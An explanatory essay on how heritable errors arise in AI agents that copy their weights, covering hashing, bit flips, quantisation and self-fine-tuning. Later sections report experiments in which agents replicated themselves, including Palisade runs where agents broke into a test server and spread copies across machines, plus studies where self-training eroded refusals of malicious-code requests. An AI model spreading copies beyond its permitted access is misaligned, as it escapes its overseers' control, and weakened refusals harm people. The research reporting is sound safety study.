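# Where heritable errors arise in AI agents whose weights are copied exactly

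## What does an AI agent pass on when it copies itself?

An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it act on a computer. The software runs some of the model's text as commands and feeds the results back to the model. Because the model is a file on a disk, an agent with access to that disk can copy the file to another machine and start a second agent from it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) discusses this as one of several ways a language model might reproduce, and credits Pan and colleagues with demonstrating it in 2024.

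The copied model is identical to the original, but the agents that descend from it may still come to differ. An agent is more than its model, and agents rewrite their instructions, patch their code, swap tools and sometimes retrain the model. A copy passes some of these changes on to all its descendants, while others disappear with it.

### The parts of an agent

A trained model consists of numbers called *weights*, which are set during training. Running the model reads the weights without changing them, so they are the same after a million questions as before the first.

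The *scaffold* is the program around the model that feeds it text, runs its commands and stores its files. *Identity files* are the text files that make one agent differ from another running on the same model. They include the system prompt (text that the scaffold places before every conversation), a persona, instructions and saved notes. *Tools* are programs that the agent can call, such as a calculator script or a search engine. Local tools are stored on the agent's own disk, and remote tools run on someone else's machine. The *environment* is everything else, including the hardware, the operating system, the network, the people and other agents that the agent deals with, and the tasks it receives.

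One example agent has a model with 70 billion parameters (weights), each stored in two bytes, which makes a 140 GB file. Its identity files total about 50 KB, roughly eight thousand words of English. Its scaffold is a code repository, a folder of source code with a record of past edits. The same repository holds scripts for a few local tools, and the agent also uses remote web search and mail services. The agent runs on a rented server. The weight file is 2.8 million times the size of the identity files, but the identity files determine whether this agent does bookkeeping or tests websites for security holes.

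*Inherited state* means everything a new copy receives from its parent: weights, scaffold, identity files and bundled tools. It does not include the example agent's rented server or search service, although the copy does receive the service's address and perhaps a password. An agent, its copies, their copies and so on form a *lineage*.

This definition assumes that the parent reproduces by copying files, and Hintze shows that other modes pass on different things. A model can write a program that trains a new model from scratch, passing on only the program. It can mutate its own weights with code that those weights produce. It can copy its weights and fine-tune the copy (train it further) on text that it also passes on, a mode that Hintze discusses but did not test. Or it can teach a child from samples of its own output. Hintze tried teaching with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained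 language models. The child received the program almost exactly but only part of the parent's knowledge, and the process took billions of tokens (word fragments) and days of computing. Copying files takes little computing and loses nothing, so an agent that can do it has little reason to reproduce another way.

### What is inherited and how it behaves

Biologists distinguish what an organism inherits from what it becomes. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the terms *genotype* and *phenotype* for this distinction in the first decade of the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* defines the genotype as a type that describes a set of hereditary constituents, usually DNA, and the phenotype as a set of characteristics such as size, shape, metabolic activity or pattern of movement.

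An agent's inherited state is analogous to a genotype, and its behaviour to a phenotype, which includes what it writes, which commands it runs and how often it finishes a task. Identical copies can behave differently because a language model usually picks each token at random according to a list of probabilities. Given the same task, two copies may take different routes, and one may fail where the other succeeds. Agents with different inherited states can also behave alike, for example when they differ only by a comment in the source code, which is never executed.

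As Hintze recounts, the mathematician John von Neumann held that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself, which it interprets to build its offspring and copies so that the offspring has one too. An agent's notes file fits this pattern fairly well. The scaffold copies the file as plain text into the new agent, and the new agent's model reads it as instructions. An edit to one line therefore changes behaviour and is copied to the next generation.

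Agents differ greatly from organisms, though, in that they can use their experience to change what they pass on. In an animal, the genome passes from generation to generation and guides the development of each body, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "no reciprocal effect" of the developed organism on that genome. An agent can use recent experience to revise its own notes, its scaffold code and, given enough computing power, its training run.

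### A test for heritability

A *heritable change* is a change in the inherited state that passes to copies of the copy after its original cause is gone. One can test for this by removing the cause, copying the copy, and checking whether the new copy still has the change.

Both precautions matter. If a gardener sows seeds from a stunted plant in the same poor soil and gets stunted seedlings, she learns nothing about the seeds, because the soil acted on both generations. To test the seeds, she has to sow them in good soil. The second copy is needed because the first may start with leftovers from its parent, such as an unfinished conversation still in memory. These can look like inheritance until the next generation starts without them.

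Hintze carried out something close to this test on very small language models. Each model, given a fixed prompt, emitted a string of program code (its genome) that trained the next model, and random errors in emitting the string changed it. To see whether such errors are inherited, he gave the ancestor 1,027 bytes of comments, which each generation copies but never executes. In one offspring, "evs." replaced the word "ever" in a comment. All 20 of that mutant's children carried the misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those children. A single random draw caused the misspelling, and it did not have to recur for the descendants to inherit the change. The experiment shows what passing the test looks like, but it is weak evidence of how a full-sized agent changes, because the models had only around a million parameters and the genome was text that they recited.

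The table applies the test to the example agent, with one invented change in each part.

| Part | Cause and change | Cause removed, in the copy's copy | Heritable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The agent fine-tunes its model on a folder of old logs, and its answers grow curt | Nobody has the logs any more; the altered numbers are still in the file | Yes |
| Scaffold | During a network outage the agent cuts the number of retries from five to one | The network works again; the limit is still one | Yes |
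| Identity files | After one irritable client, the agent notes that clients dislike questions | The client has left; the note remains | Yes |
| Local tool | To meet a deadline, the agent shortens a currency script and breaks its rounding | The deadline has passed; the script still rounds wrongly | Yes |
| Remote tool | The search provider changes its ranking, and the agent finds worse sources | The provider restores the ranking; the sources improve | No |
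| Environment | A full disk on the server makes the agent cut its reports short | The new server has space; the reports are full length | No |

The remote tool is the easiest of these to misclassify. If the search provider never restores its ranking, every generation of descendants finds worse sources, and an observer who skipped the first step of the test would call that inheritance. But the cause is the provider they all use, so they could all recover on the same day without any change to their files.

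A change that isn't heritable can also become heritable. Suppose the agent on the full disk, having lost two reports, adds a line to its notes telling it to keep reports under one page. It still writes short reports, much as it did before, but now a copy of a copy will write short reports even on a server with plenty of space. The disk's effect on behaviour was not heritable, but the note is. Organisms can't write such effects back into what they pass on. Because an agent can, observing its behaviour on the original machine can't settle whether a change is heritable.

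A heritable change is a *heritable error* if it makes a descendant worse at what its ancestor did, or moves it away from its ancestor's goals, without anyone having intended that. The broken rounding is a heritable error, and the curt answers may be one too, depending on whether somebody wanted them.

### Where the worry about copying comes from

Anyone who comes to self-copying agents from biology will first suspect that heritable errors arise during copying. They have a respectable reason, which goes back to work the chemist Manfred Eigen published in 1971 on how the first self-replicating molecules could have kept their information.

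In a model population of molecules, each molecule is a string of *L* symbols, and one string, the master, replicates faster than the rest. *Chance and Necessity in Evolution* defines the master's advantage σ as its replication rate divided by the mean rate of all the others. Each time a string replicates, every symbol has a probability *u* of being copied incorrectly, independently of the other symbols. The probability of a perfect copy is therefore (1 − *u*)^*L*.

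In the time that an average competitor makes one copy, the master makes σ copies, of which on average σ(1 − *u*)^*L* are true. So the master persists only if

σ(1 − *u*)^*L* > 1.

If the product falls below 1, the master produces true copies of itself more slowly than the others multiply. Its share shrinks towards nothing even though it's still the fastest replicator around. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − *u*) is very nearly *u* when *u* is small, gives the form that people usually quote:

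*u* < ln σ / *L*, approximately.

This is the *error threshold*, the rate of copying errors above which selection can no longer preserve the best version of a replicator. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* calls this combination of mutation rate, length and advantage the central result of quasispecies theory. A quasispecies is the cloud of near-copies around a master sequence. Past the threshold, the cloud no longer stays centered on the master and spreads out over the possible sequences.

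For example, a short RNA replicator might have 100 nucleotides (the symbols of RNA), an advantage of σ = 3, and an error rate of 1% per nucleotide. The chance of a perfect copy is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Multiplying this by σ gives 1.10, which is just above 1, so the master barely survives. At 120 nucleotides the product is 0.90, and selection loses the master. The limit for these values is about 109 nucleotides. This limit grows only with the logarithm of σ, so tripling σ from 3 to 9 doubles the permitted length.

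Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014) point out in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* that an error rate of 1% is already optimistic for early chemistry. RNA molecules made in laboratories to copy other RNA get between 1% and 4% of nucleotides wrong. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) puts the maximum length of a sequence copied without proofreading at about 100 to 1,000 symbols. Longer molecules need better copying machinery, but encoding that machinery requires longer molecules. *Hypercycle* describes this circular problem, which is usually called Eigen's paradox.

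The simple formula underestimates the error rate that real molecules can tolerate. It treats every mutant as equally inferior and ignores mutations that restore the master sequence. An RNA molecule's function depends on the shape it folds into, and many mutations don't change that shape. Szilágyi and colleagues cite two natural ribozymes (RNA molecules that act as enzymes) for which counting shape instead of sequence raises the tolerable error rate, from 3.3% to 5.3% in one and from 4.2% to 14.4% in the other. They then estimated the threshold for 305 known ribozymes and other functional RNAs, and found that all of them could persist at an error rate of 1%. Their estimate is generous because they counted any mutation that preserves the predicted fold as harmless, even one that ruins the active site.

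The bare formula seems to set an alarmingly strict limit for the example agent's weight file, which has 1.12 trillion bits. With σ = 3 again, the error rate would have to stay below about one wrong bit in a trillion. This threshold allows an average of ln σ errors per copy, here 1.1, however long the string is, and one error somewhere in 140 GB sounds like a common event.

The formula assumes that copying errors are independent and that nobody checks the copies. A computer can compare a copied file with its source, for instance by a checksum (a short number computed from each file), and discard a bad copy. A language model can therefore get its error rate *u* down to zero, which an organism can't do. If *u* is zero, (1 − *u*)^*L* equals 1 at any length, and the condition becomes σ > 1, so the best version persists as long as it is better. Hintze also argues that exact copying of weights poses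 no danger to the lineage's information. The drawback, he says, is that it gives selection no variation to work on, so an agent that replicates only in this way cannot evolve.

So the threshold gives no reason to expect decay from faithful file copying. It might still apply to the parts that agents rewrite, but "error rate per symbol" has no obvious meaning there, because an agent that replaces a paragraph of its notes hasn't miscopied each letter.

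### What mutation means in biology

Not every heritable change in an agent is a mutation in the biologist's sense. *Isolating Escherichia coli strains for recombinant protein production* defines a mutation as a permanent, heritable change in the DNA sequence that a cell can go on to replicate faithfully. This part of the definition matches the test above. Biologists also hold that mutations occur without regard to the organism's needs, and usually call them *undirected*. Macmillan's *14.1 The Rate and Nature of Mutations* states that "it makes no difference whether or not a given mutation would benefit the organism".

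Until 1943, it was an open question whether contact with a virus makes bacteria resistant to it or some cells are resistant already. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested this that year on *E. coli* and T1, a virus that kills it. A few bacteria always survive T1 and pass their resistance on. Nobody could watch a cell become resistant, so Luria and Delbrück worked out what each hypothesis predicts for many separate cultures grown side by side. If the virus induces resistance, every cell has the same small chance of becoming resistant on contact, and the cultures should end up with similar numbers of survivors. If resistance arises by chance during growth, a culture in which it arises early will contain many resistant descendants, a "jackpot", and one in which it arises late will contain few or none. The counts varied widely between cultures. As *Historical Highlight* relates, Luria and Delbrück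 concluded that the mutations were spontaneous and independent of exposure.

Mutations can be undirected even though radiation and reactive chemicals cause many of them and their rate can vary. *What is mutation?* reviews evidence that starving or damaged bacteria raise their mutation rates through regulated stress responses, and suggests that such regulation may be the rule. This weakens the textbook picture of mutation as wholly independent of circumstances, but mutating faster when starved is still quite different from producing the particular mutation that would feed the cell.

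The copying errors in Hintze's small models are undirected in this sense, occurring whether or not they would help. He followed his simplest replicator, a genome of 1,791 bytes, for three generations of 20 offspring each. Of these 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies and 17 carried substitutions, all of them lethal. In one, the instruction to save the finished model wrote it under a garbled file name, so the next step of the cycle could not find it.

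The example agent cuts its retry limit during an outage to save time. Heritable change made to reach a goal is called *directed variation*, and much of what agents do to their own files looks like it, although how far the comparison with mutation holds also depends on other criteria. A directed change can still be an error. In this case, the agent's descendants inherit the lower limit and give up after a single retry even when the network is working.

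## Does copying the weights introduce errors?

An agent can avoid passing on copying errors by checking its copied weight file against a hash of the original, because the chance that random damage gets past the check is too small to matter for any lineage. Even skipping the check is less risky than the error threshold suggests, because storage errors come in rare clusters. Figures from one large storage test imply that about one in 1,400 unchecked copies of the example agent's weight file would be damaged. Hardware faults or the agent's conversion of the weights to a smaller format can still change them before anyone computes the hash, and exact copying then preserves the change.

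### Making and checking a copy

Suppose the example agent copies its 140 GB weight file to a second rented server:

1. The first server reads the file from its disk and computes the hash.
2. It cuts the data into packets and sends them over the network.
3. The second server reassembles the packets and writes the file to its own disk.
4. The second server reads the new file back and computes its hash.
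5. A script compares the two hashes. If they match, the agent keeps the copy. If they differ, it deletes the copy and starts again.

Lower-level checks run during most of these steps. Error-correcting memory (ECC) typically stores eight extra bits with every 64 bits of data, so it can repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. Disks store a similar code with each block. On the network, every packet carries a short checksum, and the receiver discards packets that fail it. The internet's TCP protocol uses a 16-bit checksum. About one in 65,536 randomly corrupted packets will pass it, and the example agent's file takes nearly 100 million packets. Encrypted connections such as SSH add a much longer check to each packet.

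Each of these checks protects the data in only one place. A bit can flip in a server's memory after the network check and before the disk adds its own code. Comparing hashes of the two files covers the whole route, but only if the second server reads the file back from disk. If it computes the hash from data still in memory, the comparison doesn't test what the disk has stored.

SHA-256, a common hash function, mixes a file, 512 bits at a time, into a 256-bit state and outputs the final state. Changing one bit anywhere in the file changes about half of the output bits. For accidental damage, the output behaves like 256 independent coin flips, so the probability that a damaged file has the same hash as the original is about 2^-256, or 9 × 10^-78. If a lineage had produced a million damaged copies every second since the Big Bang, the chance that even one would have passed the hash check is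 about 4 × 10^-54.

A failed check costs the agent time, since it has to send the file again, but the lineage loses no information.

### Copying without the check

If the intact version of the example agent's weight file replicates twice as fast as its competitors (σ = 2), the error threshold is about 6 × 10^-13 errors per bit, or 0.7 errors per copy.

The table compares this with error rates from biology and computer hardware. The storage rate comes from a 2007 test at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as summarised in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). The memory rate comes from *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which gives it as typical of data centres. The paper doesn't state a time period for the rate, so it is only a rough guide to the error rate during one copy.

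| Replicator or hardware | Errors per base or bit | Errors per copy of the example file at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| RNA viruses | 10^-5 to 10^-3 | 11 million to 1.1 billion |
| DNA viruses | 10^-8 to 10^-6 | 11,000 to 1.1 million |
| Humans, per generation | 1.1 × 10^-8 | 12,000 |
| CERN storage test | 1.2 × 10^-9 | 1,300 |
| *Paramecium tetraurelia*, a single-celled organism with an unusually low mutation rate | 2 × 10^-11 | 22 |
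| Data-centre memory with ECC | 10^-12 to 10^-11 | 1 to 11 |
| Error threshold for the example file, σ = 2 | 6 × 10^-13 | 0.7 |

Every other rate in the table is above the threshold. Viruses tolerate high error rates because their genomes are much shorter than the weight file. HIV makes about 3 × 10^-5 errors per base, but its genome has just under 10,000 bases, so it averages only about 0.3 errors per copy. Humans get about 64 new mutations per generation and still persist, partly because many mutations do little harm.

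The storage errors were clustered, so most copies would have none, even though the average is 1,300 wrong bits per copy. If the errors were spread evenly, that rate would doom the example agent's lineage. Over six months, the CERN test wrote about 97 petabytes across 3,000 machines and found 500 errors and 128 MB of permanently corrupted data. If those errors account for all the corrupted data, they destroyed an average of about 256 KB each. The 97 petabytes would hold about 690,000 copies of the example agent's file, so 500 errors would damage about one copy in 1,400 and leave the others intact.

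If the intact version makes copies twice as fast as a competitor (σ = 2) and 99.93% of them are exact, it would average 2 × 0.9993, or about 2, exact copies in the time the competitor makes one. That is far above the minimum of 1, so the lineage would be in no danger of losing its best version even if the copies were never checked, although a few branches would inherit damage. The CERN test is old, and failing or badly configured hardware could cause many more errors.

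### Damage that a matching hash does not reveal

Matching hashes show that two files are the same. If the parent hashes its file after the file has been damaged, the damaged file becomes the reference, and every later copy matches it.

Files do become corrupted while stored on a disk. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* also summarises a study by the storage company NetApp, which followed 1.53 million drives for 41 months and recorded more than 400,000 checksum mismatches. The RAID controllers, which spread data over several disks, missed 30,000 of these, which were found only during scrubbing, when the system rereads everything it has stored.

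An agent can guard against this by keeping the hash computed when its weights were made and comparing every generation's hash with it. For an unmodified public model, it can use the publisher's hash. But every deliberate change to the weights requires a new reference hash, and later checks against that hash won't detect damage done during the change.

Bits can also flip in memory after the agent has loaded its weights. *PHOENIX* (2026) names cosmic radiation, shrinking transistors and low operating voltage as causes, and describes faults that range from a single bit to hundreds of lines of memory cells. A flipped weight can change what the running agent does, but it doesn't change the file on disk, so copies of that file don't inherit the flip unless the agent first saves the weights from memory back to disk, for example after fine-tuning.

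Processors also make arithmetic errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) uses the term *silent data corruption* for incorrect results that a processor produces without a hardware warning. Error-correcting memory doesn't catch these errors, because it stores a wrong result just as it would a correct one. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that a transient computing error leaves no trace in the hardware, which makes it harder to detect than a storage fault.

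Google, Meta and Alibaba have all observed silent corruption in their data centres. Meta found it on roughly one machine in 1,000. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs (the processors that run most large models), silent corruption caused about six (1.4%) of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is one event in about 400 years of running a single GPU. The true rate is probably higher, because Meta counted only the corruption it noticed. Silent corruption occurred every week or two while Google trained its Gemini models.

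When an agent only copies its weights, silent corruption mostly wastes time. If a processor gets the hash wrong, the hashes don't match and the agent repeats a copy that was fine. The errors matter more when the agent computes new weights. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes injecting faults into the training of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. Faults that started in one place could seriously disrupt the training. An agent that retrains its model on a faulty processor may save wrong numbers, hash them and pass them on.

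### What flipped bits do to a language model

The effect of a flipped bit depends largely on which bit it is. In the common float16 format, a weight has one bit for its sign, five for an exponent that sets its scale, and ten for its digits. Flipping the last digit bit of the weight 0.01 changes it by less than 0.1%. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies the weight by 65,536, to about 655.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) measured the average effect of flipping one randomly chosen bit in a model's weights, using three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters and 13 tasks. In the runs most like an inherited error, the bit flipped before the model began to read the prompt and stayed flipped until it finished its answer. Average accuracy fell from 42.4% to 38.2% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 61.2% to 59.3% on school mathematics, and from 76.3% to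 74.9% on ARC, a multiple-choice reasoning test. These averages don't show how the damage was distributed across flips. If every flip either had no effect or reduced accuracy to zero, about one in ten would have to reduce it to zero to produce the loss on HumanEval.

Flipping a single bit can destroy most or all of a model's accuracy. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that one random exponent-bit flip in the first five layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, cut its accuracy to 6%. A single deliberately chosen exponent-bit flip in those layers cut accuracy to 0% in all three reasoning models tested. By contrast, *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes 500 fault injections at each of several bit positions in values inside a GPU, and found that flips in the low-order bits were almost harmless.

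The harm from a flipped bit also depends on the model. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, used several attack methods to pick the 64 bits that seemed most likely to do damage in each of three models, then flipped them one at a time. They stored the affected weights as 8-bit whole numbers. Of the 64 bits that one method picked in Mistral-7B, 62 reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions by at least half when flipped. Each of the 64 bits that the same method picked in Gemma-2-2B reduced accuracy by less than a tenth. Some flips made a model give the same answer, such as a line break or the letter A, to most questions. In Llama-2-7B, at least 14 flips did this while reducing accuracy by less than a tenth.

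A model can also survive many flipped bits. In 500 trials, *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped a different random selection of about three in every ten thousand bits in the main weight matrices of OPT-125M, a small model also stored in 8-bit form. The model stayed close to normal in most trials, but 26 ended in what the paper counted as catastrophic failure.

Wen and colleagues found failures at far lower error rates when they flipped random bits in the weights of models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. On programming tasks, the faulty answers were mostly coherent text with flawed logic until the error rate passed 10^-9 per bit, or about 110 flipped bits in a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. Above that rate, all the corrupted answers were meaningless tokens. The number format probably explains much of the difference from OPT-125M. A flip in an 8-bit integer can't change a weight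 by much more than the largest weight in the same group, whereas a flip in the exponent of a floating-point weight can make it enormous.

A bit flip in the weights that ruins the model is unlikely to spread, because a replica that produces gibberish can't make another copy. Milder flips, which leave an agent fluent but perhaps slightly worse at programming, are more likely to persist in a lineage.

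### Converting the weights to a smaller format

An agent may also change its weights deliberately, using *quantisation* to store each weight with fewer bits so that the weights fit on cheaper hardware. At 8 bits per weight, the example agent's file shrinks from 140 GB to about 70 GB, and at 4 bits to about 35 GB.

Wang and colleagues give a simple version of the rule for 8 bits. Take a group of weights, divide the largest absolute value by 127 to get a step size Δ, and round each weight *w* to the nearest whole number of steps:

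*q* = round(*w* / Δ), where Δ = max|*w*| / 127.

The new file stores the whole numbers *q* and the step Δ, and the model uses Δ*q* in place of *w*. If the largest weight in the group is 0.635, then Δ is 0.005. A weight of 0.0123 is 2.46 steps, which rounds to 2, so the model uses 0.010. Every weight between 0.0075 and 0.0125 also becomes 0.010, so the original weight can't be recovered from the new file alone.

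Rounding the weights is a heritable change. If an agent rounds its weights because its server has little memory, a descendant that later moves to a bigger machine still has the rounded weights. The new file has its own hash, and later copies of it can be perfect. The change counts as a heritable error only if it does unintended harm, which an agent could check for by testing the new file before copying it.

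Repeating the same 8-bit conversion loses nothing more. The largest weight is now exactly 127 steps, so the step size stays the same, and every weight already lies on a step. Converting to 4 bits does lose more, because the same rule then allows only 15 levels, and converting back to 8 bits doesn't restore what was lost. But further round trips between the two formats change nothing, because each 4-bit level rounds to a nearby 8-bit level and then back to itself.

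Loss can accumulate if something else changes between conversions. An agent that repeatedly fine-tunes and then quantises its model rounds a new set of numbers each time. Switching between rounding schemes could also add to the loss. These conclusions come from the arithmetic of one simple rule. Measurements over many generations, with the formats that agents actually use, would be better evidence.

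### Tests in which agents copied their own weights

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues told agents to replicate themselves on machines at Fudan University in Shanghai. An agent running on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and one running on Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in 9 of 10. The researchers counted a trial as a success if the agent created a separate replica that had the same functions and stayed running. They first used 4-bit versions of both models, then repeated the experiments at full precision on a more isolated machine.

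*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test by Palisade Research, a security research group. The agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable test server and install a copy of themselves there. Excluding runs in which the agent refused, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (about 119 GB of weights) succeeded in 19% of attempts, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. In one run, a chain of Qwen3.6-27B replicas spread across four machines on three continents in under three hours. The researchers also tested Claude and GPT models, but those agents have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's.

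Neither group required a hash comparison for a replication to count as successful. Air and colleagues counted a replication as successful when the replica answered requests. This test would catch a ruined model but would probably miss most of the single-bit flips that Huang and colleagues tested. The agents moved many of the files over SSH, which would have caught damage on the network but not on either disk.

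Success rates for the 122-billion-parameter model fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The researchers gave each generation a different server to break into, so these figures don't show whether damaged copies or harder targets caused the decline. When an agent failed after handing over to the sub-agent that did the copying, it was usually because the context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) overfilled or the transfer timed out.

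Palisade also built a simulator to extrapolate from these results. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the simulation produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, assuming weakly defended targets never run out. At the CERN storage rate, about nine of those copies would pick up new damage if nobody checked them, and any replicas made from those nine would inherit the damage.

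In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public repository, instead of copying the parent's file, though nobody had told it to. The replica gets the same file either way if the parent still has the published weights, but a fresh download leaves out any fine-tuning, quantisation or damage that has changed the parent's file. The agents also gave each replica its own startup scripts and configuration files, so the scaffolds differed between generations even when the agent copied the weights directly.

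## What does a copy inherit when an agent fine-tunes itself?

A copy inherits the agent's weights as they are at the moment of copying, so if the agent has trained its model further, every descendant starts from the retrained version. *Self-fine-tuning* is further training of a model on data that the model itself produced or chose. It can make a model better at its work, but experiments have found that it can weaken a model's refusals and erase older knowledge. Related experiments show that training on another model's text can pass on habits that are not mentioned in the text.

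### One round of self-fine-tuning

Suppose the example agent wants to get better at bookkeeping:

1. It gathers examples, such as logs of its past jobs or fresh practice answers from its own model.
2. It keeps the examples that look good by some measure, such as how quickly the client closed the job.
3. A training program takes a batch of these examples and works out how to nudge each weight so that the model becomes slightly more likely to produce them. One such nudge to all the weights is a *gradient step*. The program repeats it hundreds or thousands of times.
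4. The agent saves the new weights and computes a new hash for them.
5. Every later copy has to match the new hash.

As with any deliberate change to the weights, copies that match the new hash inherit the faults along with the improvements. If the training made the agent curt, its exact copies will still be curt after a hundred generations unless somebody retrains the weights.

The agent could keep the old weights file and revert to it, but only testing the new model's behaviour can show whether it should.

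A fine-tuned file also differs from its parent in a way that a mutated genome doesn't. At the human mutation rate, a child's DNA differs from its parents' at about one letter in 90 million, and a geneticist can list the changed letters. Fine-tuning typically changes weights all over the file, each by a little. This is true even of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method that trains only a small add-on to the model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give its formula for one matrix of weights:

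*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

Here *W*₀ is the original matrix, which stays frozen. *B* and *A* are two thin matrices that the training program adjusts, *r* is their width (the *rank*), and *α* sets the size of the update. If *W*₀ has 8,192 rows and columns and *r* is 8, the program trains only 131,072 numbers, but the product *BA* has 67 million entries, and in general none of them is zero.

Rounding cancels some of these changes. In the float16 format, a weight stays the same if the update is smaller than roughly 0.02% to 0.05% of its value, so a fine-tune with small updates may leave many stored weights unchanged. An agent can also keep the original weights and save *B* and *A* in a separate file. The inherited state then includes both files, and a copy that leaves out the second one reverts to the older model.

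### How errors enter the loop

Training a model on its own answers sounds as if it should change nothing, and under ideal conditions it does change nothing on average. Write *p*(*y*) for the probability that the model gives answer *y* to some prompt. Training on *y* moves the weights in the direction ∇log *p*(*y*), which raises the (log) probability of *y* fastest. Averaged over answers that the model itself generates, the first step is

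Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = 0,

because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Each answer pulls the weights its own way, and over all the model's answers the pulls cancel. This assumes an unlimited number of answers, no selection among them, and the same prompt during training as during writing. Real agents break all three conditions.

With a limited number of answers, the pulls don't quite cancel. Suppose 60% of the example agent's answers are short and 40% are long. In a random sample of 1,000 answers, the share of short ones will typically be about 1.5 percentage points above or below 60%, and training will teach the model that slightly wrong share. This error is called *sampling noise*, and it would differ between two siblings (copies of the same parent) with the same instructions, because each generates its own answers.

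Selection has a much larger effect. Suppose clients close jobs faster when the answer is short, and the agent's filter therefore keeps 90% of short answers but only 50% of long ones. The training set is then 73% short. If the new model reproduces that share and the agent repeats the process, the share rises to 83% and then to 90%, since each round multiplies the odds of a short answer by 1.8. The aim was good bookkeeping, but the agent's reward (the measure it selects by) favoured brevity. If a mistaken reward comes with the instructions, both siblings have it and drift in the same direction. Comparing them with each other would not reveal the drift, so someone would have to compare them with their ancestor.

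The choice of training data can introduce errors that all siblings share or errors particular to one of them. If siblings are told to train on their own logs, the data will differ because they worked for different clients. One that spent the month with a client who wanted everything in capital letters may train that habit into its descendants. If they are all told to train on the same folder, they would share whatever errors it contains.

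The training program also adds randomness. It shuffles the examples, and LoRA usually starts from random numbers, so two siblings that train on identical data end up with different files. This randomness may matter less than the data. In experiments on how traits pass between models through number sequences, Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating the data mattered much more than the seed for training on it.

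### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents a working version of the loop, called SEAL. The model reads a new passage of text and writes a *self-edit*, in this case a list of statements that follow from the passage. A LoRA fine-tune on this list changes the model's weights. The model then answers questions about the passage without the passage in its context.

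A second loop trains the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five candidates, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of the model on each. They kept the candidate that led to the most correct answers and trained the model to write more like it. They did this twice.

Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the bare passage raised this only to 33.5%. Training on self-edits raised it to 39.7% before the second loop and 47.0% after it, slightly better than the 46.3% it reached with training data written by the larger GPT-4.1. In another experiment, a model with a billion parameters chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the researchers tested it on just eight puzzles and had picked only puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings.

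A copy of a SEAL model would inherit both the facts the model has learned and its way of writing self-edits, which affects all later training. If the reward favoured a bad style of self-edit, descendants would go on teaching themselves badly even after someone corrected the reward. In the SEAL experiments, the reward came from questions with known answers, which a deployed agent seldom has. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, but if it misread the passage, the same error could appear in both the self-edit and the questions used to test it.

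They also measured a heritable error directly. They gave the model a series of passages, updated the weights after each one, and retested it on all the earlier passages. Its scores gradually declined as the edits accumulated, but never collapsed completely. Machine-learning researchers call this decline *catastrophic forgetting*. The training had no term that rewarded the model for remembering.

SEAL changes only the weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that improves the scaffold around the model.

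### How self-training weakened refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence of harm in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They call it *misevolution* when an agent's changes to itself lead to undesirable results that nobody intended, and they looked for it in the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the order in which the scaffold calls the model and combines its answers).

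Three of the tests used the same benchmark of 160 requests for malicious code, so the table can compare how often the agent refused before and after it changed itself.

| Pathway | What the agent did | Part of the inherited state | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A coding model with 7 billion parameters trained on tasks it had set itself | Weights | 31.3% | 0.6% |
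| Memory | A coding agent condensed three rounds of past work into written strategies | Identity files | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Tools | Agents wrote their own tools and used them again | Bundled tools | No such test | No such test |
| Workflow | A search program rearranged the steps of a coding agent to raise its test scores | Scaffold | 36.3% | 5.6% |

For the model pathway, Shao and colleagues mainly tested four models that other researchers had trained using Absolute-Zero. In this method, a model invents programming puzzles, solves them, and earns a reward when a Python program confirms the solution. On three sets of harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell in all 12 comparisons, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. One set has more than 21,000 requests, so chance in the choice of requests can't explain the drop there.

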